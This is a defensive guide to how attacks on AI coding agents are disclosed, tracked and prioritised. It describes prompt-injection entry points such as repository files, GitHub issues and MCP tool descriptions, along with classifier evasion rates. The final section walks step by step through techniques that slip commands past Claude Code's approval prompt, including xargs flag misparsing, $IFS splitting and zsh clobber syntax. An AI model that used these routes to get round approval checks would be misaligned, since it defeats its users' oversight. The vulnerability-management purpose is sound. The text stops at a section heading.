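# Tracking and responding to published attacks on AI coding agents

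## What coding agents do and how their vulnerabilities are made public

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Cursor. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent can then work by itself for minutes or hours. It often runs on the developer's machine and under the developer's account, so it can access whatever the developer can, including source code, passwords in configuration files and keys to company servers. An attacker who takes control of the agent gets the same access. Since 2025, vendors and outside researchers have regularly published ways to take control of agents, along with fixes for many of them.

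### One task, from request to command

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools to read and edit files, run commands and fetch web pages. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses "fix the failing tests" as an example. The model first requests a run of the project's test suite, and the harness returns the error messages. The model then finds, reads and edits the relevant source files and runs the tests again. Each request depends on the previous result, so the developer cannot know in advance which commands the model will request.

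The first command runs the tests. Before it reaches the operating system, Claude Code's harness compares it with any rules that the user or the user's employer has written. A deny rule blocks the command and an allow rule lets it through. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode, a setting for the whole session. In Manual mode, the user sees an approval prompt and accepts or refuses the command. In auto mode, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes in detail, read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder go ahead, and a second model, the classifier, reviews nearly everything else. Claude Code strips the contents of files and web pages from what it sends to the classifier, so hostile text in a file cannot reach the classifier directly.

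Since version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in VS Code start in auto mode unless someone has chosen otherwise. Anthropic justifies the switch by arguing that many people had stopped reading the approval prompts. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all checks. Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 testers, in which a research vendor replaced one approval prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic is making a case for its own product, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk in the study environment, so developers on real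 projects may refuse more often. It is harder to attribute the drop during a session to low stakes, since the stakes didn't change.

Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* distinguishes approval, which determines whether a command runs, from the sandbox, a set of operating-system limits on the files and network addresses that an agent's commands can reach. Inside Claude Code's sandbox, the test run can by default write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and it needs approval to contact a new server. Outside the sandbox, the same command has all of the developer's access.

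Sandbox defaults differ between products. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default, with the network off and writing limited to the project. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and when turned on it covers only shell commands, not the built-in tools that edit files and fetch web pages. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can request to retry it outside, and an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry without a prompt. Anyone judging whether an installation is safe has to check these settings, because a product can have a sandbox that is turned off or doesn't cover every tool.

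### Where outside text and code get in

A coding agent's model reads error messages and source files along with the developer's request. An outsider who wrote any of that text can use it to attack the agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text where an agent will read it and words it so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

Repository files are the most obvious place. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists four kinds: the README, source files with their comments, skill files (reusable instructions for a type of task) and AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that the harness loads automatically. An attacker can change any of them by taking over a maintainer's account or by slipping the change into a pull request (an outsider's proposed edit) that a maintainer accepts.

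Often the attacker doesn't need the edit to be accepted. Anyone can open an issue on a public project, and an agent that helps with maintenance will read it. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent reads a hostile issue on the code-hosting site GitHub while holding an access token that also covers other repositories. The agent can use the token to access all of them without confirmation for each file, so a stranger's public issue can lead it to access private code.

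In that attack, the agent reaches GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI programs to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that supplies these tools, with a written description of each for the model to read. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) explains how an attacker can hide instructions in these descriptions, so that they reach the model before it uses the tool. A server's operator can also offer a harmless tool, wait for the user to approve it, and then change it.

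Web pages carry the same risk, and vendors put a layer between the page and the model. Anthropic has a separate model read most pages and passes only its answer to the main model. By default, Codex searches a stored index of the web instead of live pages, though OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. Plugins combine several entry points in one download. Anthropic's plugins can contain skills, MCP servers and hooks (actions the harness runs automatically at fixed moments, such as the start of a session).

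Project settings work differently because the harness acts on them without involving the model. A repository can include a settings file that approves certain commands in advance, or a configuration file that starts an MCP server. Claude Code therefore shows a trust prompt when the user first opens a folder, and holds back some of the repository's settings until the user accepts. It has a separate prompt for the project's MCP servers. Google's *Trusted Folders* describes a similar Gemini CLI prompt, which was off by default as of August 2026.

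Datadog Security Labs tested Codex CLI 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185 and found that, once the user had accepted the trust prompt, a repository's settings could start the repository's own code before the user typed a first request.

Hostile code can also succeed without persuading the model of anything. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted code in 20 real repositories. The code tried to send a secret to a test server. They then had Codex, with the GPT-5.4 model, carry out ordinary tasks in those repositories, 1,920 runs in all. The attack succeeded 45.5% of the time when the task was to run the tests and 8.6% of the time when it was to fix a bug. They attribute the difference to agents treating test files as infrastructure and not inspecting them, whereas fixing a bug involves more selective reading and less execution. Smaller runs with OpenCode and Claude Code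 showed the same contrast between tasks, although the rates varied a good deal.

Zhu and colleagues also added security rules to the agent's instructions. The agent gave warnings more often, but successful attacks did not clearly decline, often because the warning came after the code had run. An approval prompt would probably have helped little, since the user would have seen only the usual command for running the tests. A sandbox with no network access is better protection because the code can still run but cannot send the secret out.

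### Flaws that an update fixes, and a weakness that no update removes

A successful attack may exploit the harness, the model or both. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) distinguishes what an attacker gets a model to decide from what happens when that decision reaches the operating system.

Harness flaws are ordinary software bugs. For example, Claude Code before version 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had answered the trust prompt. The vendor fixes the bug in a new version, and every machine that installs it is no longer vulnerable to that particular attack.

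Susceptibility to prompt injection has no such fix. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, trace it to how language models take in text. The developer's request, the project's files and live web content all arrive as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), with no structural boundary between the trusted parts and the rest. Training and filters can make attacks succeed less often, but they can't add that boundary.

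Attacks on coding agents now succeed much less often. When Liu and colleagues tested 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot with 314 hostile instructions in rule files, between 41% and 84% succeeded. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran a different set of attacks for Anthropic. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with auto mode's safeguards off. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with an automatic reviewer on and 19.03% with full access. The ranking deserves little weight because Anthropic commissioned the test, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since. The two sets of attacks also differ too much to measure the decline precisely.

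A test in which no attack succeeds doesn't mean that the weakness is gone, either. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built synthetic attacks to find where Anthropic's classifier fails. The classifier missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Fixing an ordinary bug would have cut the miss rate to zero for the attack in question. Anthropic tells users that no system is completely immune.

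The organisers of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that pays for working attacks, made the same distinction in their rules. An entry had to break a security boundary during common use of the agent, and attacks that only persuaded a model to produce forbidden output were excluded. According to Rashidi, contestants still demonstrated real vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and one bug in Codex earned $40,000. Advisories follow roughly the same division, because an advisory needs to name a fixed version. Someone who tracks them will hear about harness flaws, but will have to manage the model's susceptibility mainly by limiting what the agent can reach.

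### From a private report to an installed fix

Several of the Pwn2Own attempts against Claude Code and Codex used vulnerabilities that the vendor already knew about. This is normal under coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and the details become public once users can install it. Finders commonly set a deadline, often 90 days, to keep the vendor from ignoring the report.

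Vulnerabilities are usually made public in an advisory, a notice that names the affected and fixed versions. Miggo's *CVE-2025-59536* reproduces the few-sentence advisory for Claude Code's trust-prompt flaw. The advisory describes the bug, states that an attack requires the user to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder, thanks the finder, and notes that users on automatic updates will already have received the fix.

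A handful of abbreviations surround every advisory:

- **CVE** (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the system of public identifiers. One identifier, such as CVE-2026-25723, stands for one vulnerability.
- **CNA** (CVE Numbering Authority) is an organisation that may assign those identifiers within a stated scope, for example a software company for its own products.
- **CVSS** (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10, according to how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much harm would follow. The trust-prompt flaw scored 8.8. The basic score does not reflect whether anyone is actually using the flaw.
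- **KEV** (Known Exploited Vulnerabilities) is a catalogue in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists flaws that attackers have already used.
- **EPSS** (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) gives a forecast: the probability that someone will exploit a given CVE within the next 30 days.

Five dates matter to a defender. The table shows them for an invented agent whose version 4.1 skips the approval prompt for certain commands.

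| Date | Event | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Report to the vendor | The researcher and the vendor know about the flaw |
| 20 March | Release of the fix | Version 4.2 is available, and automatic updates begin to install it |
| 10 April | Publication | The advisory and its CVE appear, and attackers can read them too |
| 14 April | Appearance in databases and scanners | A company's scanner starts to flag version 4.1 |
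| 24 April | Installation on the machine | A developer who had turned automatic updates off installs version 4.2 |

The disclosure lag is the time from the release of the fix to the advisory, here 21 days. The exposure window is the time from when the vulnerability becomes public to when the fix is installed on a given machine. For the developer in the table it lasts 14 days, and four of those pass before the scanner can flag the vulnerability. A colleague whose agent updated itself on 21 March has no exposure window, although both unknowingly ran the vulnerable version for weeks.

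The three weeks of silence protect users only partly, because from 20 March anyone can compare version 4.1 with version 4.2 and try to work out what the vendor fixed. A researcher may also publish before the vendor has a fix, in which case the exposure window opens while there is nothing to install. The defender then has to rely on a sandbox or a detection rule, which is a machine-readable description of suspicious content or behaviour used to raise an alarm or block an action.

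## Finding the disclosures and reading an advisory

An advisory names a product and a range of versions, so it helps only defenders who know which software their company runs. They should keep an inventory of every coding agent, editor extension, plugin and MCP server, plus every build pipeline that starts an agent. Each entry needs a version and an update channel, such as automatic updates, a package manager, an app store or an administrator who installs new versions by hand.

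### Several version numbers for one product

Vendors often number the parts of a product separately. In early September 2026, OpenAI published three CVEs for Codex, all about repositories whose settings for Git (the program that tracks changes to source code) could start an attacker's command. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) lists four builds of Codex:

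| Codex build | Affected versions | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Command line | 0.102.0 to 0.130.0 | 0.131.0 |
| Desktop, macOS | 260202.0859 to 26.513.31313 | 26.519.22136 |
| Desktop, Windows | 26.304.38 to 26.513.40821 | 26.519.21041 |
| Desktop, Microsoft Store | 26.304.38.0 to 26.513.4821.0 | 26.519.2081.0 |

A laptop can have two of these builds at once, and updating one does not update the other. A script that compares a repaired Store copy with the fixed version for ordinary Windows will wrongly report the copy as vulnerable, because 2081 is less than 21041.

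Editor extensions have their own version numbers. stack.watch's *Anthropic Claude Code* includes a June 2025 flaw in Claude Code's extensions, which Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.24 for VS Code and 0.1.9 for the JetBrains editors. According to the advisory, users should check the version in each editor's extension list. The version of the command-line program would not have shown whether an extension had the fix.

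For pipelines, the settings matter as much as the version. In April 2026 Google published a notice about Gemini CLI's headless mode, in which the agent runs with no user present. The tool trusted working folders automatically in that mode, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Programmierwerkzeuge mit eigenen Lücken* (2026), and Google fixed this in version 0.39.1. Pipelines that download the newest version on every run got the fix automatically, but a pipeline that pins an older version stays vulnerable until someone edits its file, because no developer is there to see an update message.

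Agents that run on a vendor's servers have no version that a customer can check. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists a flaw in one such agent through which an attacker could obtain credentials and GitHub access tokens from a session, until the vendor fixed it on 31 March 2026. Customers had nothing to install, but they needed a list of the tokens they had given the agent so that they could decide which to replace.

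### Where each vendor publishes

Anthropic publishes Claude Code's advisories on the security page of the program's public GitHub repository. GitHub has usually assigned the CVEs, but that may change because the CVE Program made Anthropic a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July 2026. *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) lists Anthropic's scope as software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* give a CNA the first opportunity to assign identifiers within its scope, so Anthropic now makes the initial decision about whether a flaw in Claude Code gets a number. Anyone who filters CVE records to keep only those assigned by GitHub should drop the filter.

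Some Anthropic advisories have no CVE, so a tool that looks up CVEs will not find them. In September 2025 the company reworded Claude Code's trust prompt because the old text had not made clear that accepting it let the agent execute files in the folder without asking again. The advisory for that change, which Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) reproduces, has only a GHSA number, the identifier GitHub gives to advisories on its own site.

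Anthropic also runs a vulnerability dashboard, which covers flaws the company found in other people's software, not flaws in Claude Code. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers by 2 November 2026.

OpenAI is also a CNA, and its policy of 20 November 2025 sets out which flaws get a CVE. OpenAI generally assigns one to an exploitable and important flaw in software it distributes, such as Codex CLI, including flaws that require user action. It generally assigns none for problems on its own servers, misconfigurations, informational findings or defence-in-depth fixes, which add a layer of protection where no exploitable flaw exists. Reports about model behaviour, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), go to a separate channel.

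The policy leaves two gaps for a defender. It applies to flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, so a flaw that OpenAI's staff find and fix may reach users only as a vague line in the release notes. It also does not mention prompt injection. An injection that exploits a bug in the harness would seem to qualify for a CVE, but one that only gets the model to follow malicious instructions looks closer to the "policy bypasses" that OpenAI excludes. OpenAI lists its confirmed CVEs on its trust portal, but because of these gaps the Codex release notes are worth reading too.

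Google, Microsoft and GitHub are all CNAs, but no single page collects the notices for their coding agents. Google published the headless-mode notice as a GitHub advisory. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, lists Copilot flaws in its Security Update Guide, alongside flaws in Windows and Office. In September 2026, Provimedia, a German company that sells a checking tool for coding agents, tried to count the year's vulnerabilities. Mittelstand Cafe reports that Provimedia could not properly count those in Copilot, Codex or Gemini CLI because the tools' own repositories do not hold all the notices.

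Cursor publishes advisories in its GitHub repository, and GitHub usually assigns the CVE number, as it did for NVD's *CVE-2025-64107* (2025). Someone watching only the repository would have missed CVE-2026-63093, a flaw in Cursor for Windows that the security firm Mindgard found. Cursor had not published an advisory for it, and another CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), VulnCheck, assigned the number.

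Amazon, whose coding agents include Amazon Q Developer and Kiro, assigns its own CVEs and publishes its notices in the AWS security bulletins.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has also become a CNA, a role it announced as part of its work on securing AI agents. TechInformed quotes the initial scope as "addressing vulnerabilities in our software tools", meaning the Alliance's own, so someone who finds a flaw in an independent MCP server cannot get a CVE number there.

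Many small agents and plugins have makers that are not CNAs, and their CVE numbers may come from a large AI company. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which such companies assign CVEs to flaws that their models find in other people's products. They are not allowed to do this if the supplier is a CNA. Otherwise they contact the supplier, and after 72 hours they can assign and publish a CVE if no other CNA has done so. The maker of a small plugin could therefore see a public CVE before it has a fix, although the pilot asks participants to minimise such cases.

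### How a record reaches a scanner

There were 502 CNAs by the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Nobody can follow that many one by one, so most companies depend on databases that collect their records and on scanners that search them.

CVE-2026-25723, a Claude Code flaw from February 2026, took the usual route:

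1. Anthropic wrote an advisory in its repository, and GitHub reserved a CVE on 5 February and published it the next day. Both dates are in the CVE Program's official record, MITRE's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Command Injection via Piped sed Command* (2026).
2. GitHub's reviewers added the advisory to the GitHub Advisory Database and tied it to a package, in this case `@anthropic-ai/claude-code` on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software.
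3. OSV, an open database of vulnerabilities in open-source packages, imported GitHub's file. OSV's *GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4* (2026) was in place within two and a half hours of the CVE.
4. The NVD copied the CVE record, as it does with every one. Three days later its analysts enriched it, which means that they added a severity score and the product's name in a standard format, the CPE (Common Platform Enumeration).

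Some scanners read the list of installed packages and look up each name and version in OSV or GitHub's database. Others identify the programs on a machine and search the NVD for matching CPEs, which works only if someone has added CPEs to the vulnerability's entry.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the NVD, announced that from 15 April 2026 it would enrich only the records it considers most important, including those for flaws listed in the KEV catalogue and flaws in what it defines as critical software (NIST, 2026). The rest still appear in the NVD, marked as lowest priority. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA had supplied one, and it moved the whole backlog from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The NVD's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in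 2025, more than ever before, but still fell behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference on the day of the change, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

When a record has no CPE, a scanner that relies on CPEs finds no match and reports a vulnerable machine as clean. NIST still scores some coding-agent flaws itself, including CVE-2026-50548, a Cursor flaw from June 2026, while the NVD record of the hosted-agent flaw has only GitHub's score and a note that NVD's assessment is "not yet provided". A defender can email NIST to ask for a particular record to be enriched, but it is hard to know which records to ask about when the scanner has not flagged them.

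Matching on packages avoids this dependence, but a scanner may miss a copy of Claude Code that came from Anthropic's own installer or inside another program, because the OSV record describes the npm package. For coding agents, it is safer to collect version numbers directly from each machine and compare them with the vendor's advisory.

### One product under two names

In late November 2026, RadicalNotion.AI had two lists of CVE records for Claude Code, under different spellings of the vendor's name. *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* listed 34 records, three of them with a known public exploit. *Anthropic claude code Vulnerabilities* listed 26, two of them with a public exploit.

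The two spellings come from different sources. GitHub's CVE records use "anthropics", the name of Anthropic's GitHub account, as the vendor name, while NIST's analysts write "anthropic" in the CPE. The copy of CVE-2026-25723 at GCVE (2026) contains both, and the change log in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026) shows that "Anthropics" was added on the morning of 9 February and "Anthropic" four hours later.

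At least some records have both names, so adding 34 and 26 would count those flaws twice. But at least eight records in the longer list are missing from the shorter one, and someone subscribed to alerts for "anthropic", the obvious spelling, would have missed them.

Other counts differ for other reasons. stack.watch lists 17 entries for 2026, the latest dated 13 May, but two are for Claude Desktop, a separate program. Provimedia found 15 for the year up to 29 September. Removing the Desktop entries leaves stack.watch with 15 as well, but the lists still differ because only Provimedia's includes CVE-2026-46406 and CVE-2026-54316. stack.watch also shows an average severity of 0.00 for both 2025 and 2026, while RadicalNotion.AI calculates 7.1. The zeros look like missing data, and they would put Claude Code at the bottom of a list sorted by severity.

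Cursor, which is made by Anysphere, has the same problem. In GCVE's copy of CVE-2025-64110, the vendor is "cursor" in GitHub's section and "anysphere" in NIST's. RadicalNotion.AI's pages from mid-2026 list 23 records under *cursor Vulnerabilities*, 19 under *anysphere cursor Vulnerabilities* and, two months later, 22 under *Anysphere, Inc. Vulnerabilities*.

Provimedia's method is a reasonable defence. It searched the NVD's text for "Claude Code" and "Cursor", then checked the results against the vendor and product names in the CVE Program's own list, and the two searches agreed. Provimedia also warns against using the totals to rank the products' safety while vendors report flaws so differently. It has a product to sell, but the warning is right because a vendor following OpenAI's policy can fix many flaws without creating any CVE records.

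### CVE-2026-25723, field by field

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | CVE-2026-25723, GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4 |
| Package | `@anthropic-ai/claude-code` on npm |
| Affected versions | All before 2.0.55 |
| Fixed version | 2.0.55 |
| Precondition | Ability to execute commands through Claude Code with "accept edits" on |
| Effect | Writing to protected folders and outside the project |
| Severity | 7.7, High (GitHub); 6.5, Medium (NIST) |
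| Weakness class | CWE-20, CWE-78 |
| CISA's assessment | Exploitation: none. Automatable: no. Technical impact: total |

The description explains the bug in a sentence. Before running a shell command, Claude Code checks whether it would write to a protected file. This check did not work properly when the `echo` command passed its output to `sed`, a command that edits text. Such a command could therefore write where it should not, including to the `.claude` folder, which holds the agent's settings.

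**Affected versions.** OSV starts the range at 0 and notes that the version that introduced the bug is unknown, so it lists every version before the fix as affected. A script has to compare the parts of a version as numbers. If it compares them as text, 2.0.9 comes after 2.0.55 and looks safe.

Secondary databases sometimes get the **fixed version** wrong. OpenCVE's page has the line "No vendor fix or workaround currently provided" directly above an AI-generated recommendation to install 2.0.55. The vendor's advisory settles such contradictions. Even a correct fixed version covers only the attack route that the vendor closed, and later versions can reopen it. In November 2025, Claude Code 2.0.34 stopped running a certain Git command before the user had answered the trust prompt. The Hacker News reports that Manifold Security, a security company, found the same behaviour in version 2.1.193,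 from June 2026. A scanner that treated every version from 2.0.34 onwards as fixed would have missed it.

The attack's precondition is that "accept edits" is on, which lets Claude Code change project files without asking each time. The attacker also needs a way to make the agent run the command, most likely a prompt injection. Defenders need to know whether their developers use that mode and whether their agents read text from strangers. If both are true and the update has to wait, turning the mode off closes this route in the meantime.

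**Severity.** GitHub and NIST scored the same bug with different versions of CVSS and different assumptions. GitHub assumed that the attacker needs no account, that the user is only passively involved, and that the attack does high harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST assumed that the attacker needs a low-privileged account, that the user isn't involved, and that the attack harms only integrity, so the attacker can change data but not read it. GitHub's assumptions fit a coding agent better, because someone who can rewrite the agent's settings can probably then run code and read files. A company that repairs "high" flaws in a week and "medium" ones in a month would set a different deadline depending on which database it used.

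NIST's score can be higher or lower than GitHub's, so no fixed adjustment converts one to the other. According to Mittelstand Cafe, NIST scored CVE-2026-35603 at 7.3 and CVE-2026-46406 at 6.1, while GitHub scored them at 5.4 and 4.4. Both are Claude Code flaws that mainly affect computers with several users.

**Weakness class.** CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a public list of types of programming error. CWE-20 is poor input checking, and CWE-78 is letting input alter a command that the operating system runs. The class is most useful for spotting repeats. stack.watch lists an earlier Claude Code flaw, CVE-2025-64755, which also came from misreading `sed` and which Anthropic fixed in version 2.0.31. Two such bugs so close together suggest that a third is likely, and that a sandbox that limits where commands can write protects better than either fix alone.

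Automatic updates had already delivered this fix too, so a company that leaves them on only has to confirm that they ran.

### Why the usual rankings put coding agents low

A security team with thousands of open vulnerabilities usually sorts them by CVSS, EPSS and KEV, but none of the three provides much information about coding agents.

CVSS scores bunch together, and Claude Code's records average 7.1, so a rule such as "high severity first" selects much of the list without ranking it. The base score also ignores what the agent can reach, though the same flaw is far more serious on a machine that holds the keys to a company's servers than on a student's laptop. CVSS has optional fields for adjusting a score to local circumstances, but they are all blank in the public record of CVE-2026-25723 because only the company using the agent can fill them in.

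EPSS gives CVE-2026-25723 almost no chance of exploitation within 30 days. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-25723* lists a probability of 0.12%, higher than for about 31% of all CVEs. WatchStack's *Command injection bypasses file write restrictions in Claude Code* (2026) lists 0.26% and no public exploit code. The Cursor flaw CVE-2025-64110 stood at 0.39% on 6 November 2026, according to GCVE. These forecasts may be right, but low scores also partly reflect where attacks are monitored. EPSS is trained on recorded attacks, and recording works best for servers on the open internet, where sensors can detect attackers scanning for targets. Those sensors can't detect a hostile file that an agent reads on a developer's laptop.

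In late November 2026, the KEV catalogue contained none of the Claude Code records in either of RadicalNotion.AI's lists, and none of the Cursor records in the site's June and August lists. CISA adds a flaw only when it has a CVE, evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, so a prompt injection without a CVE cannot enter the catalogue, however many attackers use it.

The AI software that did enter KEV in 2026 is mostly software that other computers can reach over a network:

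- Langflow, a platform for building agents, appears repeatedly. CISA added one flaw in March and another on 5 August, when federal agencies got two days to fix it, as The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) reported.
- LiteLLM, which passes requests on to language models, was among seven additions in September, along with the workflow tool Kestra and the web framework Starlette, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).
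- Trivy, a security scanner that many build pipelines run, entered in March after attackers published a malicious release of it.

A company that uses coding agents may well run some of these beside them, so KEV belongs on the watch list even if no agent ever appears in it. The March case also shows that an attacker may need only the advisory. The cloud security company Sysdig saw the first attempts to exploit Langflow within 20 hours of the advisory, when no exploit code was public. The attackers had built their exploits from the advisory's description, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). Langflow was an easy target because anyone on the internet could send requests to an exposed copy without logging in. To use a Claude Code flaw, an attacker must first get a developer to open a malicious repository or an agent to read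 malicious text. That slows the attack but doesn't make it any harder to build an exploit from the advisory.

In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and defer action on lower-risk ones. That is sensible for a long list, but a company that copied the idea and measured risk by KEV alone would defer every Claude Code flaw in RadicalNotion.AI's lists. CISA's own assessment of CVE-2026-25723 is a better guide than any of the three rankings. In it, CISA recorded that nobody was known to be exploiting the flaw and that an attacker could not easily automate it, but that a successful attack would give total control.

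### A watch list and an order of work

No single source covers every agent, so a workable list combines several. Most of them offer email alerts or feeds.

| Source | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Security pages of the Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI repositories on GitHub | The vendor's own wording, including notices without a CVE | Flaws that outsiders publish without the vendor |
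| OpenAI's trust portal and the Codex release notes | Confirmed CVEs, and hints of fixes that got none | Most server-side problems |
| Microsoft's Security Update Guide and AWS's security bulletins | Copilot, Amazon Q Developer and Kiro | Other vendors' agents |
| GitHub Advisory Database or OSV, searched by package name | Plugins, MCP servers and libraries | Copies that did not come from a package registry |
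| The CVE list, searched by description and by every spelling of the vendor | Records from other CNAs, such as VulnCheck | Anything without a CVE |
| KEV | Attacks on the servers and tools around the agent | Nearly everything about the agent itself |
| Security researchers' blogs and the trade press | Flaws with no fix or no CVE | Nothing systematic, since coverage depends on who is looking |

Checking a new item against the inventory is often enough to close it. If nobody runs the product, or every copy already has the fix, the defender notes the date and closes the item. The defender can handle the rest in the following order, which depends on what an attacker needs and could gain, and use scores only to break ties.

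1. **Flaws that attackers are already using.** These include KEV entries for neighbouring software such as LiteLLM. If the software held passwords or keys, replace them as well as updating.
2. **Flaws that let a stranger's content run commands without approval.** The Gemini CLI flaw belongs here for any pipeline that processes pull requests from the public.
3. **Flaws that depend on a setting the company uses.** CVE-2026-25723 belongs here if developers work with "accept edits" on, and drops to the next routine update if they don't.
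4. **Flaws that need an account on the same machine.** CVE-2026-35603 requires a Windows computer with several users, so on personal laptops it can wait.

A research post without a CVE goes into the same queue, but the defender has to write the advisory. It should include an internal number, the product, the versions the researchers tested, the preconditions, any workaround and a date to check it again.

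Manifold Security's post of September 2026, which The Hacker News summarises, is a good advisory to practise on. It reported eight flaws in seven agents, all involving Git settings. Four had no fix at publication, and only one, in the open-source agent goose, had a severity score. An entry for Qwen Code, another of the agents, would record that Manifold confirmed the flaw in versions 0.19.6 and 0.22.3, that no fix existed on 1 September, and that the attack works only if the repository arrives with its hidden `.git` folder intact. A shared archive or a USB stick preserves that folder, but an ordinary download through Git does not copy the attacker's settings. Until a fix appears, developers can delete the `.git` folder from any archive they receive before starting the agent in it. Manifold also found the pattern in more agents than it named, so a company whose agent is not in the post should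 test the agent or ask the vendor before closing the item.

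## Attacks that get a command past the user's approval

Claude Code shows a trust prompt when the user opens a folder and an approval prompt before it runs a risky command. Most of its published flaws bypass one of these prompts. CVELogic lists 20 CVEs for Claude Code up to May 2026. In seven, the harness misjudged a command and allowed it to run without approval. In another seven, a project's code or settings took effect before the user answered the trust prompt, or without the prompt appearing.

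### When the harness misreads a command

Claude Code doesn't ask for approval to run commands that only read data, because approving every command would be tiresome. These commands are difficult to recognise, and *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how the harness identified them in 2025. It used a built-in list of commands that normally just read and print text, such as `echo`, `man`, `sort` and `sed`. Some of these have options that can start another program, so the harness also checked the text of each command against a pattern that excluded the dangerous options. If the text matched the pattern, the command ran without a prompt.

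RyotaK, a security engineer at GMO Flatt Security, found eight ways to fit a pattern and still run any command. One of them used `xargs`, a tool that passes a list of items to a second command. The harness allowed `xargs` only if the second command was harmless, such as `echo` or `grep`. An attack would go like this:

1. The attacker hides instructions in a file or web page, and they lead the model to request an `xargs` command. It contains a short flag, then the name of the attacker's program, then the word `echo`.
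2. The harness's pattern assumes that every flag is followed by a value. It therefore takes the program's name for the flag's value and `echo` for the second command, and skips the approval prompt.
3. The shell starts `xargs`, for which this particular flag has no value. `xargs` runs the attacker's program and hands it the word `echo` as an ordinary argument.

The other seven exploited similar gaps. The pattern for `man` left out an option that names a program to run. Git accepts shortened option names, so an abbreviation of a forbidden option got through. Bash replaces `$IFS` with a space only after the harness checks the command, so what looked like one word became several. These flaws share the number CVE-2025-66032, and Anthropic fixed them in version 1.0.93. The advisory, reproduced in the GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), mentions only `$IFS` and short flags, so someone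 who read it without RyotaK's post would have underestimated the problem.

CVE-2026-24887 involved `find`, which searches for files but can also delete them or start a program for each one. According to OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026), a parsing error let untrusted commands run through `find` without the approval prompt until version 2.0.72. The advisory doesn't describe the error in more detail, so attackers have less to copy and defenders have little to base a detection rule on.

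CVE-2026-24053 allowed Claude Code to write files outside the project folder without asking the user for approval. Its command check was meant for Bash and incorrectly parsed the "clobber" syntax in zsh, the default shell on Macs. This syntax overwrites an existing file even where the user's shell settings forbid it. Only zsh users were exposed, according to the GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026), and version 2.0.74 fixed the flaw.

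To exploit any of the three CVEs, an attacker must first get text into the model's input and have the model act on it. Models now act on such text less often, but the approval prompt is meant for the cases where they still do. Auto mode would probably not have caught these commands either, because read-only actions skip its classifier as well as the approval prompt.

### Why lists of safe and dangerous commands keep failing

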